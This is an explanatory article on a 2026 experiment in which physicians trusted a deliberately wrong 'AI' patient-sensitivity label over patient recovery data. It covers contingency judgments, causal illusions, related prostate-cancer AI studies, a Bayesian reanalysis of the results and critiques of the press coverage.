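# The July 2026 study of physicians, wrong AI advice and contradicting patient recovery data

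## AI patient classification and how a treatment's effect is judged

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had supposedly classified as "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to a new drug. The classification was wrong, and the physicians could have discovered this because they saw whether the patient recovered after each decision. On average, they still gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and afterwards they rated it as more effective for that group.

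This was a psychology experiment with fictional patients. The researchers, not an AI system, assigned the patients' labels, and a computer program determined which of them recovered. The experiment imitated an increasingly common situation in medicine, in which a doctor reads a patient's classification on a screen, chooses a treatment, and later sees how the patient does.

### Software that sorts patients

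A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, an overview from the US government's health-IT office, lists computer alerts and reminders, order sets for particular conditions, documentation templates and help with diagnosis, among other things. These tools all combine medical knowledge in a form that a computer can use with data about the individual patient.

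A patient classification system is a decision-support system that sorts patients into categories. Hospitals had such systems long before the current wave of AI. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), the direct forerunner of the physician study, mentions the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments use to sort arrivals into five levels of urgency. It also mentions Diagnosis Related Groups, a scheme from the early 1980s that was meant to cut hospital administration costs. The scheme did cut those costs, but it is less clear whether it improved care.

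The categories in the physician study sort patients by expected response to a drug, which neither of the other schemes does. An existing commercial test, ArteraAI, does this for prostate cancer. Men who have radiotherapy for the disease can also take drugs that suppress male hormones for a few months. The drugs lower the risk that the cancer spreads, but they can cause hot flushes, loss of libido, muscle loss and weaker bones, and most men would never develop distant metastases on radiotherapy alone. ArteraAI combines scanned biopsy slides with ordinary clinical data and returns two results. The prognostic result is the man's risk of distant metastases within ten years. The other, which doctors call predictive, indicates whether the hormone drugs would make a difference for him. The two are easy to confuse, but a man can be at high risk and gain nothing from the drugs.

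Such labels do change treatment decisions. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, recorded what 200 men at 28 Australian centres decided with their doctors before and after they saw the ArteraAI report. Fifty-five decisions changed. Of the 74 men who had chosen the hormone drugs, 52 decided against them, and of the 126 who had decided against the drugs, 3 changed their minds. The software had marked 85% of the men as unlikely to benefit, so there was much more scope for changes away from the drugs than towards them. The trial had no control group, and two of the researchers work for the vendor, so the size of the shift deserves some caution. The men and their doctors also did not always follow the label. Of the 30 men whom the software marked as likely to benefit, 17 ended up without the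 drugs, and 12 of those 17 had a low ten-year risk to begin with.

Whether the label is right is a separate matter, and the way to check it makes clear what a label like this means. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, went back to a finished trial that had randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone drugs. They had already fixed their model, including the cut-off on its continuous score that separates "likely to benefit" from the rest, and they now applied it to the men's stored biopsy slides. The estimated share of men with distant metastases after 15 years came out like this:

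| AI label | Without hormone drugs | With hormone drugs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to benefit (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% | about 10 points |
| Unlikely to benefit (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% | about half a point |

So the evidence supports the label for metastases, although Spratt and colleagues found no such difference between the two groups in overall survival. The finding on metastases depends on all four percentages. An oncologist who trusted the label completely would give the drugs to every man in the top row and to nobody in the bottom row. If the trial's figures held in that clinic, the oncologist would see metastases after 15 years in about 4% of the first group and 7% of the second, but couldn't tell from those two figures whether the label was any good. That would also require the rates for untreated men in the top row and treated men in the bottom row, and following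 the label leaves no such men to observe.

### Four cells and two recovery rates

Anyone who judges a treatment from experience has the same bookkeeping to do, with or without AI. Each patient either got the treatment or did not, and either recovered or did not, which makes four kinds of case. Psychologists usually give them letters:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | a | b |
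| Not treated | c | d |

The recovery rate among treated patients is a/(a + b). Among untreated patients it is c/(c + d). The contingency, written ΔP, is the first rate minus the second:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

A positive value means that patients recover more often with the treatment than without it, zero means that the treatment makes no difference, and a negative value means that it hinders recovery (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2023, *Recent advances in the study of the illusion of causality*).

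People tend to forget the second rate, and a small example shows why it matters. The numbers come from *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965), which used them for eye colour and hair colour rather than patients. Ten people take a drug and eight recover. Five people do not take it and four recover.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
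| Treated | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Not treated | 4 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The recovery rate was 0.8 both with and without the drug, so ΔP is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the drug had no effect. But a doctor looking back on these fifteen patients would remember mostly people who took the drug and got better, and twice as many recoveries with the drug as without it.

A more careful doctor might compare the number of cases that suggest the drug works (treated and recovered, untreated and still ill) with the number that suggest it does not. That gives 8 + 1 = 9 in favour and 2 + 4 = 6 against, so the drug still looks useful. The psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who studied how children come to understand correlation, treated this method as the advanced stage, which children usually reach at about 14 or 15. But Jenkins and Ward pointed out that it is reliable only when half the patients are treated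 or half of them recover. Here two thirds of the patients took the drug and four fifths recovered, and those two uneven totals alone produce the surplus of supporting cases.

Plenty of complaints behave like this. Acute headaches mostly pass within hours whatever one does. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues describe a test on 100 headache patients in which 80% get better with the drug and 80% without it, and report that people who see such a pattern usually conclude that the drug works. (Researchers call this mistake a causal illusion.)

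If a doctor treats everybody, the bottom row of the table, for untreated patients, is empty and ΔP can't be calculated. An 80% recovery rate could then mean that the drug caused every recovery, if nobody would have recovered without it. The drug could also be useless, if 80% would have recovered anyway, or harmful, if everyone would have.

ΔP can also misrepresent a treatment's effect, because it compares two groups of patients and the comparison is only fair if the groups are otherwise alike. In clinics they often differ, since doctors may give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, or mainly to those strong enough to tolerate it. Randomized trials exist largely to remove this problem. It hardly arises in the laboratory, because the experimenter sets the chance of recovery with and without the drug and keeps everything else the same. That is why researchers in this field have broadly treated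 ΔP as the correct answer when assessing people's judgments, as Yarritu and Matute (2015) note in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*.

When patients are given one of two labels, each label has its own table and its own ΔP. The label "highly sensitive" is correct only if ΔP is larger for the patients who have it. A higher recovery rate among them is not enough, since they might have recovered without the drug. In the physician study, the researchers set ΔP to the same value for both labels, so the labels carried no information about the drug's effect.

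### Playing doctor in the laboratory

The physicians' task has a long history. In an early version from 1963, the psychologist Jan Smedslund gave student nurses decks of patient cards and asked whether a certain symptom went with a certain disease. The symptom was equally common in patients with and without the disease, but nearly all of the students reported a connection. Their answers seemed to depend on the number of cards that showed both the symptom and the disease (cell a of the table). Smedslund drew a severe conclusion about the reasoning of adults without statistical training. According to *"The Concept of Correlation in Adults" Comes of Age* (2020), a retrospective on that work, later research softened his conclusion by showing that people's judgments also depend on what they expect, how the cases are distributed across the four cells, and how the experimenter presents them.

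Jenkins and Ward replaced the cards with a task closer to treatment, in which people act and then see what follows. Their first experiment used 50 college graduates employed by the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. On each of 60 trials, half of them pressed one of two buttons, and a panel then showed one of two outcomes, which for some participants were "score" and "no score". The other half watched the same events on a second display. At the end of each problem, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much control the choice of button had given over the outcome. Across the three experiments that Jenkins and Ward reported, these ratings rose and fell with the number of successes and were unrelated to how much control the buttons actually gave. Spectators were no more accurate than the people pressing the buttons, and practice on selected examples did not improve accuracy.

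The 2026 task is very nearly the same as this one, with "give the drug" and "do not give the drug" in place of the buttons, and "recovered" and "did not recover" in place of the lights. Both have 60 trials and a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers have used the medical version for decades, and it is still a standard tool. The disease and drug are usually invented so that participants can't draw on outside knowledge. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, high school students who had taken part in a lesson on causal illusions imagined being doctors, chose whether to treat each of 40 fictitious patients, and then rated the drug. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues write that people are "quite good" at estimating contingencies, and that the errors appear under particular conditions, such as a high rate of recovery.

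The task has two forms. In the passive form, participants read finished records, and the experimenter decides how many patients fall into each of the table's four cells. In the active form, which the physicians completed, participants choose whom to treat. Their choices don't affect the chance that a treated or an untreated patient recovers, but they do determine how many of each the participants see. Someone who treats nearly everyone learns a lot about how often treated patients recover but very little about how often untreated patients do.

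A prior belief about a treatment can therefore affect how people judge it by changing how often they choose to give it. Yarritu and Matute told half of their participants that eight in ten patients had recovered after taking a drug, and the other half that eight in ten had recovered without taking it. In the task itself, 80% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The two groups judged the drug differently, and the difference was mediated by how often they had chosen to give it. In a second experiment, participants did not have that choice, and the expectation had no detectable effect of its own.

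In 2025 Vinas and colleagues studied expectations about the patient rather than the drug. Their participants were internet users with no required medical background. Half of the 60 patients had a plus sign for high sensitivity to the drug and half had a minus sign for low sensitivity, although the drug worked equally well for both. The researchers also varied the budget. In the experiment with an effective drug, participants who believed the budget was tight gave the drug mostly to the plus patients. Participants with a generous budget treated both groups at similar rates, so they could judge the drug fairly in both, but they too rated it as more effective for the plus patients. Uneven treatment therefore cannot fully explain the difference in ratings, and the labels seem to have also influenced the final judgment directly.

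The earlier participants had no training in judging treatments, so Vinas and colleagues tested whether medical training protects against a wrong label when the outcomes are visible. They recruited physicians, told them that an AI had done the classifying, and left out the comparison of budgets. They did not include a group of laypeople, so the study can show whether physicians go wrong but does not directly measure how much their training helps.

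There were good reasons to expect either result. Research on expertise suggests that experts learn more actively and systematically than novices and are better at filtering out irrelevant information. But earlier studies had found clinicians prone to some of the same errors as other people, including overconfidence and automation bias (accepting a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself). Medical training might even make physicians more likely to accept a wrong label. Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to work within established classifications and protocols and not to challenge them without a strong reason. This is sensible when the system is well tested, because one doctor's patients are a small sample compared with the research behind a guideline. However, a doctor with this habit could notice that the recoveries of 60 patients do not fit the label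 and still accept it.

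## The two experiments and their results

### Who took part

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians through Prolific, a website whose members take part in research studies for pay. They invited members who worked as doctors, spoke fluent English and had not been in any of the group's earlier experiments. They had never used the site's profession filter before, so they also asked everyone whether they worked in healthcare and whether they worked as a doctor, and nobody answered no to either question.

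The first experiment had 120 participants, a number set by the budget. Six were excluded for failing an attention check in the instructions and nine for failing another in a questionnaire at the end, which left 105. The second experiment had 121 participants, one more than planned because of a technical error. Three were excluded for failing the attention check, which left 118.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
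|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 120 | 121 |
| Analysed | 105 | 118 |
| Average age | 38.6 years | 36.6 years |
| Average professional experience | 13.1 years | 10.6 years |
| Most common specialties | General medicine (28), pediatrics (9) | General medicine (34), internal medicine (13) |

The paper also reports 58 women and 47 men for each experiment. The total of 105 is correct for the first experiment but 13 short for the second, so someone probably copied the line from the first. None of the results depend on these counts.

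The only evidence of participants' professions is what they reported themselves. Vinas and colleagues list this as a limitation, but argue that people seldom forget or deceive themselves about their job. That's true, but it doesn't rule out people pretending to be doctors to get into a paid study, and asking them a second time is unlikely to catch them. If many laypeople did get in, the sample would have behaved more like the laypeople in the 2025 study, and physicians would look more similar to everyone else than they really are. The paper gives no evidence of how likely this is.

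Real doctors who sign up for online studies may also differ from those who don't, and the paper does not report which countries the participants worked in. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with a lot of training in clinical research might be more ready to check a label against patients' recoveries. They asked about specialty and years of experience but do not report testing whether either made a difference.

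The researchers preregistered both experiments. For the main comparison in Experiment 1, they planned an analysis of variance but reported a paired t-test, which gives the same result when there are only two conditions.

### Sixty patients with Lyndsay syndrome

The researchers asked the physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug that was still in development and not yet proven effective. The physicians read that an AI agent had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, and that high-sensitivity patients were more likely to improve with it. The researchers deliberately didn't say how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, because a description of the system could have made it look more or less trustworthy.

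Each physician then saw 60 patients one at a time in random order, 30 with each of the two AI labels. Every patient had "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease, and the physician saw no medical history, other illnesses or test results. The physician decided only whether to give the drug, and the screen immediately showed whether the patient had recovered. Vinas and colleagues estimated ten minutes in total for the 2025 version of the task, which also had budgets, so each patient took only a few seconds.

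The chance of recovery depended only on whether the patient had received the drug. In the 2025 study, the researchers checked that the recovery rates people saw were close to the programmed ones. They report no such check for the physicians.

After the last patient, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been for each of the two groups, on a scale from 0 ("completely ineffective") through 50 ("moderately effective") to 100 ("completely effective"). Vinas and colleagues treat the contingency as the correct rating, so if 70% of patients recover with the drug and 20% without it, the correct rating is 50.

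This scoring is a disputable convention. A doctor might reasonably think that a drug that raises recovery from 20% to 70% is more than "moderately effective", so rating it 65 or 70 isn't much of a mistake. The comparison between the labels doesn't depend on this convention. The drug had exactly the same effect in high-label and low-label patients, so whatever rating a physician considers right for one group is also right for the other.

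### Experiment 1: a drug that works

In the first experiment, the drug was effective under both labels, with the 70% and 20% recovery rates just mentioned. On average, the physicians gave it to 89% of the high-label patients (about 27 of 30) and 56% of the low-label patients (about 17 of 30).

On average, every two doses that physicians withheld led to one fewer recovery. If the physicians had treated the low-label patients as often as the high-label ones, each physician would have given the drug to about ten more patients, about five more of whom would have recovered. Vinas and colleagues point out that a wrong label can lead to discrimination against a group of patients who would have benefited from a good treatment.

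Physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 on average for high-label patients and 51 for low-label patients. By the researchers' scoring, they overrated the drug by about 20 points for the first group and were almost exactly right, on average, for the second. But individual ratings for the low-label patients varied widely (the standard deviation was 24.3 points, against 14.7 for the high-label patients), so many physicians must have rated the drug much too high or much too low for that group.

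### Experiment 2: a drug that does nothing

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 70% without it, again under both labels. Vinas and colleagues call such a treatment a pseudomedicine, meaning one that is presented as potentially useful but has no evidence behind it. They deliberately chose a high recovery rate, which makes causal illusions more likely, so the ratings might have been lower for a disease that few people recover from.

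The physicians gave the useless drug to 78% of the high-label patients and 37% of the low-label patients. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was 0 for both.

| | High-label patients | Low-label patients | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: treatment rate | 0.893 | 0.557 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness judgment (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 | 0.70 |
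| Experiment 2: treatment rate | 0.783 | 0.368 | 0.95 |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness judgment (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

The effect size d in the last column is the average difference between the two labels, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across physicians. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All four differences are statistically significant (p < .001 for each).

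Vinas and colleagues also tested whether the ratings in Experiment 2 were above zero, and found very large effect sizes of 4.08 for the high-label patients and 1.91 for the low-label patients. These figures are less impressive than they look because the scale stops at 0, so any mistake could only raise the average. A physician who had no idea and chose the middle of the scale would have given a rating of 50. Guessing can't explain the high-label ratings, which were well above 50 and fairly close together. The low-label average of 47.2 is harder to interpret, since it could mix physicians who thought the drug worked moderately well with others who didn't know.

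The ratings in the two experiments are nearly the same, although the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in one and had no effect in the other. The paper doesn't test this comparison. Both high-label ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Physicians who considered only how often treated patients recovered would have given about that rating both times.

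Physicians did, however, give the useless drug less often than the useful one, by 11 percentage points for high-label patients and 19 points for low-label patients. The experiments used separate samples, and physicians were not randomly assigned between them, but given the spread that the paper reports, gaps of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also have an obvious explanation, since physicians saw four out of five untreated patients stay ill in Experiment 1, while most untreated patients recovered in Experiment 2. These outcomes seem to have affected how freely physicians used the drug, but had little visible effect on how well they thought it worked.

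Within each experiment, Vinas and colleagues also looked at whether physicians who used the drug more often rated it more highly. For low-label patients, the correlation between use and rating was 0.40 in Experiment 1 and 0.57 in Experiment 2. For high-label patients it was weaker, at 0.15 (not statistically significant) and 0.23. The result in Experiment 1 may have been weak because most physicians gave the drug to nearly all of their high-label patients, which left little variation in use to compare with the ratings. The researchers think the uneven treatment may have produced the uneven ratings, as it partly did in their 2025 study, but they add that this design cannot prove it. The influence could also run the other way, because a physician who comes to believe in a drug will give it more often.

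### How many physicians followed the label?

The paper says that "most" physicians treated the high-label patients more often and rated the drug higher for them, but it reports only averages, which don't show how many physicians did so. The same average ratings could have resulted if fewer than half of the physicians had rated the drug much higher for high-label patients and the rest had seen no difference.

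The effect sizes give a rough estimate of how many physicians treated high-label patients more often. If the differences between the labels were normally distributed across physicians, a d of 0.91 or 0.95 would mean that 82% or 83% of physicians did so. For the ratings, the same calculation gives about three in four. The assumption of normality can't be exactly right, because a treatment rate cannot go above 1 and many physicians were probably close to that limit for their high-label patients.

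If the estimate for the ratings is about right, about 55 of the 223 physicians did not rate the drug higher for the high-label patients. They may have noticed that the labels were wrong, or they may have answered carelessly, and the averages can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Vinas and colleagues have put their data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so anyone can count these physicians instead of relying on the estimate.

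The paper's other claim about "most" participants, that they came to believe a useless drug worked, is better supported. The physicians' ratings of the drug for high-label patients averaged 67.6 with a standard deviation of 16.6, so at most 12 of the 118 physicians could have given a rating of 20 or below, however the ratings were distributed.

### Opinions about AI made no clear difference

Vinas and colleagues had expected the label to have more influence on physicians who thought well of AI. After the physicians in Experiment 1 had finished with the patients, the researchers measured their opinions of AI. The physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification on a five-point scale from "very unreliable" to "very reliable". They also completed a standard 20-item questionnaire on attitudes toward AI in general, which gives separate scores for positive and negative attitudes.

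On average, the physicians rated the classification's reliability 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", even though they had just treated 60 patients whose labels made no difference to how well the drug worked.

But these ratings did not predict who followed the label. Physicians gave the drug to high-label patients more often than to low-label patients, to about the same degree whether they considered the AI reliable or unreliable (p = .84 for the interaction). General attitudes had no significant effect either, although the result for positive attitudes was fairly close to significance (p = .07).

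This null result deserves some weight, but it has several problems. The prediction was about the gap between the two effectiveness judgments, but the paper's tests use treatment rates. Vinas and colleagues write that opinions about AI did not affect the judgments either, but they don't show that analysis. The degrees of freedom in the reliability test also fit 99 physicians rather than 105, and the paper does not explain the difference. A sample of 105 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.27 or stronger, so the study could easily have missed a modest influence. A strong one would probably have shown up, at least in the treatment rates.

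The researchers suggest that people may hold implicit attitudes toward technology that differ from what they report in a questionnaire, but they did not measure such attitudes. They dropped both measures from Experiment 2, so the finding comes from a single sample.

### From labels to "recommendations"

Press reports mostly described the physicians as following an AI's recommendations. In the health-technology press, DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes the AI as "recommending more doses" for the highly sensitive patients. In Russia, Век's *ИИ ошибся, но врачи поверили* ("The AI was wrong, but the doctors believed it", 2026) refers to incorrect recommendations and blind faith in diagnoses.

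In the experiments, the AI gave physicians a label about expected sensitivity to a drug, and they had to decide for themselves how to act on it. The AI made no recommendations, and it made no diagnoses because every patient had the same disease. The looser wording used by journalists starts in the paper, which has "AI suggestions" in its title and often calls the label a recommendation.

Physicians in Experiment 1 treated more than half of the patients the AI labelled "lowly sensitive", but they could have accepted the label and still done so. A drug that works less well for someone may still be worth giving, particularly in a task that mentions no side effects. If the label had meant "do not treat", the physicians would have been overruling the AI for those patients, which hardly fits with blind faith. The gap between their effectiveness judgments is therefore better evidence that they accepted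 the label, because there they were reporting what they believed about the drug.

Some of the coverage strays further from the experiments than this. According to Век, neither medical education nor experience protected the doctors. The claim about education is a fair reading, but the researchers did not test the effect of experience. DHInsights attributes the result to "professional laziness", which the researchers did not measure. It also says that the doctors in Experiment 2 missed the drug's failure even when they saw evidence that their patients "had not healed". But 70% of those patients recovered, and the failure was hard to notice because most patients did well with or without the drug. In the same article, the lead author accurately says that the recovery rate was the same whether or not the physicians gave the treatment.

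The study also appears in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, classifies the experiments as an "AI incident", with physical injury as the type of harm. The stated reason is that the use of an AI system led directly or indirectly to patient harm, but the experiments involved no AI system and no patients. The entry's summary and reasoning are labelled as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

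Vinas and colleagues are more careful than much of this coverage. They write that their materials may be too artificial and simple to generalize from confidently, and advise caution in applying the results to real decisions until there are studies in more realistic conditions.

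## What the recovery data could have taught each physician

In their summary for general readers, Vinas and colleagues write that the physicians "did not use the available information to override the erroneous classification". For this to be true, the physicians must have been able to see the recoveries, and the recoveries must have contradicted the label clearly enough to make a careful person doubt it. The physicians must also have ended up with roughly the belief they started with.

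The screen showed each recovery right after the decision. But the physicians saw the recoveries one at a time, with the two labels in random order, so checking the label properly meant keeping eight counts in their heads, four for each label. They also had fictional patients to treat, and a doctor who wants to heal people has little reason to leave some of them untreated for comparison. The 2025 version of the task told participants to heal as many patients as possible, and Vinas and colleagues note there that stressing this goal usually makes causal illusions stronger.

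### What an average physician saw

The two tables below do not appear in the paper. They combine its average treatment rates, rounded to whole patients, with the recovery rates that the researchers programmed. They show the results for a hypothetical physician who treats patients at the average rates and whose patients recover at exactly the programmed rates, so some of the recovery counts are fractions.

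| Experiment 1 | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-label, treated | 27 | 18.9 | 70% |
| High-label, untreated | 3 | 0.6 | 20% |
| **High-label, all** | 30 | 19.5 | 65% |
| Low-label, treated | 17 | 11.9 | 70% |
| Low-label, untreated | 13 | 2.6 | 20% |
| **Low-label, all** | 30 | 14.5 | 48% |

A physician who counted recoveries would have seen 65% of the high-label patients recover, compared with 48% of the low-label patients. The physician produced this difference by giving an effective drug to ten more patients in the high-label group, so it is not good evidence for the label, even though it looks like it. A physician who had favoured the low-label patients to the same degree would have seen them recover more often.

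The label looks wrong only if one compares treated patients across the two labels, because 70% of them recovered under each label. Vinas and colleagues anticipated this problem, predicting lower ratings for the low-label patients partly because physicians would see fewer of them recover.

Comparing the treated patients is enough only if the two groups would have done equally well without the drug. The average physician had too few untreated high-label patients to check this assumption, though it was a natural one because everyone had the same disease. With only three such patients, the observed recovery rate can't be 20%. If none of them recovers, the drug seems to add 70 percentage points, and if one does, 37. A physician could therefore do all the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong figure for the high-label group. Physicians who treated all 30 high-label patients couldn't calculate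 a figure for that group, because they had no untreated patients to compare them with.

| Experiment 2 | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-label, treated | 23 | 16.1 | 70% |
| High-label, untreated | 7 | 4.9 | 70% |
| **High-label, all** | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Low-label, treated | 11 | 7.7 | 70% |
| Low-label, untreated | 19 | 13.3 | 70% |
| **Low-label, all** | 30 | 21 | 70% |

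In Experiment 2, the totals were not misleading. Whichever way a physician calculated the recovery rate, it came to about 70%. Yet the physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the high-label patients, slightly more than the 18.5 points in Experiment 1. So misleading totals may have contributed to the gap in Experiment 1, but something else must have produced it in Experiment 2. (One count did still differ there. About 16 high-label patients took the drug and recovered, against about 8 low-label patients, and people tend to give such cases too much weight.)

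### How far a careful learner would have moved

The evidence against the label was real, but whether it was strong enough depends on what the label meant. The physicians learned from the instructions that highly sensitive patients were more likely to improve with the drug, but not how much more likely. One physician might have expected 70% of treated high-label patients and 50% of treated low-label patients to recover, while another might have expected 70% and 30%. In Experiment 1, the actual rate was 70% for both groups.

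Bayes' rule shows how much the data should have weakened each of these beliefs. It multiplies the initial odds that the label is right by the ratio of the data's probability if the label is right to its probability if the alternative is right. The calculation here uses the published averages but is not in the paper. It assumes that the learner has a perfect memory and considers only two possibilities at a time, which makes learning easier.

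The three views do not differ on the treated high-label patients, and all are compatible with a 20% recovery rate among untreated patients. Only the treated low-label patients can help a physician choose between the views. Before rounding, the average physician had 16.7 such patients, of whom 11.7 recovered and 5 did not.

If the label means 70% versus 50%, each recovery among these patients is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. Each failure to recover is only 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. Multiplying over all the patients gives

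1.4^11.7 × 0.6^5 ≈ 4

so the data favour equal sensitivity by about 4 to 1. If the label means 70% versus 30%, the same calculation gives

(0.7/0.3)^11.7 × (0.3/0.7)^5 ≈ 290

or about 290 to 1.

Suppose a physician began with odds of 9 to 1 that the label was right, which is 90% confidence. If the label claimed a 20-point difference, the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the physician should still be 69% confident. If it claimed a 40-point difference, the odds fall to 9 to 290 and the confidence to 3%. Nobody measured how much the physicians trusted the label at the start, so the 90% is only an illustration, and the answer changes a lot with it:

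| Confidence in the label at the start | Afterwards, if it means 70% versus 50% | Afterwards, if it means 70% versus 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 69% | 3% |
| 99% | 96% | 25% |

A careful learner could therefore finish Experiment 1 still believing the label, if the label described a fairly small difference and the learner had good reason to trust it. Such a learner would also report a gap between the two groups. Someone who began with 90% confidence in a 20-point difference would expect a gap of 18 points before the evidence and about 14 after it. The physicians' average gap of 18.5 points is not very far from 14, if one reads the 0 to 100 scale as the researchers do. A learner who began with 90% confidence in a 40-point difference should have gone from an expected gap of 36 points to about one.

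Many physicians also had less evidence than the average suggests. Treatment rates for the low-label patients varied a good deal (the standard deviation was 0.30), and a physician one standard deviation below the average gave the drug to only about eight of them. The physicians who followed the label most closely therefore had the least opportunity to find out that it was wrong. With average luck, eight treated patients favour equal sensitivity by about 2 to 1 over the 20-point label and 14 to 1 over the 40-point label. After seeing those results, someone who started out 90% confident in the 40-point label should still be about 40% confident in it.

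Luck also affects the evidence. If each recovery is an independent draw, the chance that ten or fewer of 17 treated low-label patients recover is more than one in five. Exactly ten recoveries would slightly favor the 20-point label. The program may have allowed less variation than this, since in the 2025 study Vinas and colleagues designed the task to keep the totals close to the intended rates.

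### Why the useless drug is harder to excuse

In Experiment 2, the physicians could also have noticed that the drug had no effect on anyone, but on average they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the high-label patients.

The useful evidence here comes from the patients who did not get the drug. Across both labels, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. If the drug had been as good as the one in Experiment 1, where recovery rates were 70% with the drug and 20% without it, only about 5 of those 25 should have recovered. The same method as before, applied to the published averages, gives odds of nearly 3 million to 1 in favour of a useless drug over one that good. A physician who counted only the six or seven untreated high-label patients would still have had evidence favouring a useless drug by about 44 to 1.

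The recovery data could not rule out a small benefit. The evidence from all the untreated patients is only about 8 to 1 against the drug raising recovery from 50% to 70%. A physician could reasonably have finished Experiment 2 thinking the drug might help a little. But a physician could see without a formula that a drug can't be responsible for most recoveries if people recover just as often without it.

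Trust in the AI is a weak defence for this mistake. The label was about which patients would respond, and physicians had been told that nobody had yet proven the drug effective. A trusting physician could still have taken "highly sensitive" to imply that the drug does something, which seems a fair account of what physicians expected at the start. It does not explain why they would have kept the belief, because even someone 99% sure that the drug was strong should have changed their mind after seeing evidence of 3 million to 1 against it.

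The physicians may also have expected few people to recover on their own, since they had read that the disease was rare but nothing about how it usually develops. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (2019) reports two experiments in which a preliminary phase led participants to expect that the outcome would be common or rare. Participants who expected a common outcome were less inclined to see a cause that wasn't there, while those who expected a rare one had a strong causal illusion even under conditions that normally produce little or none. A doctor who assumes that untreated patients stay ill will credit the drug with each recovery. But the physicians did not have to rely on this assumption, because they saw most of their untreated patients get well.

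The data in Experiment 2 were also stronger evidence against the label. If 70% of patients recover without the drug and the drug adds 20 percentage points for high-label patients, 90% of them should recover with it. The average physician saw only 70% recover. That is evidence of about 37 to 1 against the label, and it should have reduced an initial confidence of 90% to about 20%. Yet the gap in the physicians' ratings was no smaller than in Experiment 1, where a careful learner could still have believed in a 20-point benefit.

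If physicians had simply reported how often treated patients recovered, that would help explain the high rating, but they should then have rated the drug just as highly for the low-label patients.

### Nobody asked the physicians what they believed at the start

Measuring a change in belief takes at least two measurements, but the researchers asked for effectiveness judgments only once, after the sixtieth patient. They asked about the AI's reliability only after that. The average gap of 18.5 points in Experiment 1 could therefore mean that physicians began with a gap of about that size and ignored everything they saw, that they began with a gap of 40 points and closed more than half of it, or that they began with no strong view and convinced themselves of one.

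The treatment rates don't show whether physicians learned either, because the paper averages them over the whole session. Physicians could have reached the 56% rate for low-label patients in Experiment 1 by treating 56% of those patients throughout, or by treating 30% of the first fifteen and 82% of the last fifteen, which would clearly show learning. For the 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues published curves of how treatment changed over the 60 patients, but the paper on physicians reports no such curve.

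The study also had no group of physicians who received a correct label. Comparing the two groups would show whether the recoveries affected the gap between the ratings at all. If physicians reported a gap of 40 points when the label was right and 18.5 when it was wrong, they would have learned a good deal from their patients. If both gaps were 18.5, they would have learned nothing about the label. In their 2025 paper, Vinas and colleagues list the lack of a correct classification as a limitation, and the later experiments share it.

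*Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task* (Lee, Chow and colleagues, 2023) did measure beliefs before and after people saw the cases. Its participants were members of the public rather than physicians, and no AI sorted anything for them. In one of the two experiments, they imagined being scientists who had to find out whether a drug affected recovery from a newly discovered disease. Before seeing any cases, 48 of them distributed 20 balls among five possibilities: the drug strongly prevents recovery, weakly prevents it, has no effect, weakly causes it or strongly causes it. Most spread their balls over more than one possibility, so a single rating would not have shown how unsure they were.

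At the start, the participants clearly leaned towards thinking that the drug worked. They then saw 48 cases in which half of the patients got the drug and half recovered, with no connection between the two. Afterwards, they gave "no effect" more balls than any other option. Their lean towards thinking that the drug worked was significantly smaller but had not disappeared, and the ordinary single rating was still above zero.

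The usual design, with one rating at the end, would have detected a causal illusion and missed the learning. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish bias in what people believe beforehand from bias in how they revise those beliefs. A physician whose final rating is too high may have either or both.

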